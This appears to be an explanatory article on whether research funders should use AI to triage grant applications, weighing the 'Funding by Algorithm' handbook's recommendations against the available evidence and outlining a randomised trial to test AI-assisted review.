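**Larger grants** mean fewer competitions to run, and the Croatian committee also recommends bigger teams and four-year projects. But each decision then matters more, and Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, said at an event Salmon describes that bigger isn't always better in the humanities and social sciences.

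For a call with many short applications, distributed review looks like the best of these options, because every proposal still gets several readers who know the field. It works less well when proposals contain commercial secrets that rivals shouldn't see.

### What has been tested from the handbook?

*Funding by Algorithm*, the 2025 handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues, gives research funders the most detailed advice available on using AI. It came out of twelve workshops with funders between June 2023 and April 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *GRAIL* page. Its recommendations therefore summarise experience, and most have not been tested in experiments.

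Some of the proposed practices are sensible but so general that they would be hard to test. The handbook, for example, advises funders to start from a problem instead of a technology, build on their existing values, and adapt every tool to their own circumstances. The table covers the more specific proposals.

| Proposal in the handbook | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Test the software on past applications | Several tests, with very different levels of accuracy |
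| Keep people involved in decisions | Mixed: people often overrule the software, but not reliably in the right cases |
| Regularly re-check a sample without AI | A few small checks, such as MIT Solve's 80 decisions |
| Document data and models | No known test of whether this improves funding decisions |
| Set up a dedicated oversight structure | No known comparison between funders with and without one |
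| Randomly assign live applications to manual or AI-assisted triage | No known published trial |

The handbook's advice on human involvement is the most open to question. It calls the trust of staff, leaders and applicants the essential criterion for using AI effectively. Trust helps people accept a system, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that people can trust a tool too much. The handbook also suggests that where high accuracy is needed, AI could act as a pre-filter that gives people suggestions. A similar arrangement changed people's decisions in the Solve experiment, so funders shouldn't assume that a final human review makes the result accurate.

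The handbook's proposal for a randomised trial is more useful. The funder would randomly assign each application in a live call to manual or AI-assisted triage, with people overseeing every decision, and then compare the awards and the time spent. The handbook recommends the "la Caixa" trial as a starting point, although that trial ran the software alongside normal review and didn't use randomisation.

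One call would be enough to measure how much time AI-assisted triage saves, but probably not how many winning applications it loses. If a call with 700 applications and 35 grants were split in half, each half would contain about 17 winners. If triage lost a fifth of the winners in its half, the difference would be three or four grants, which could easily happen by chance. Several funders would have to run the same trial and combine their results.
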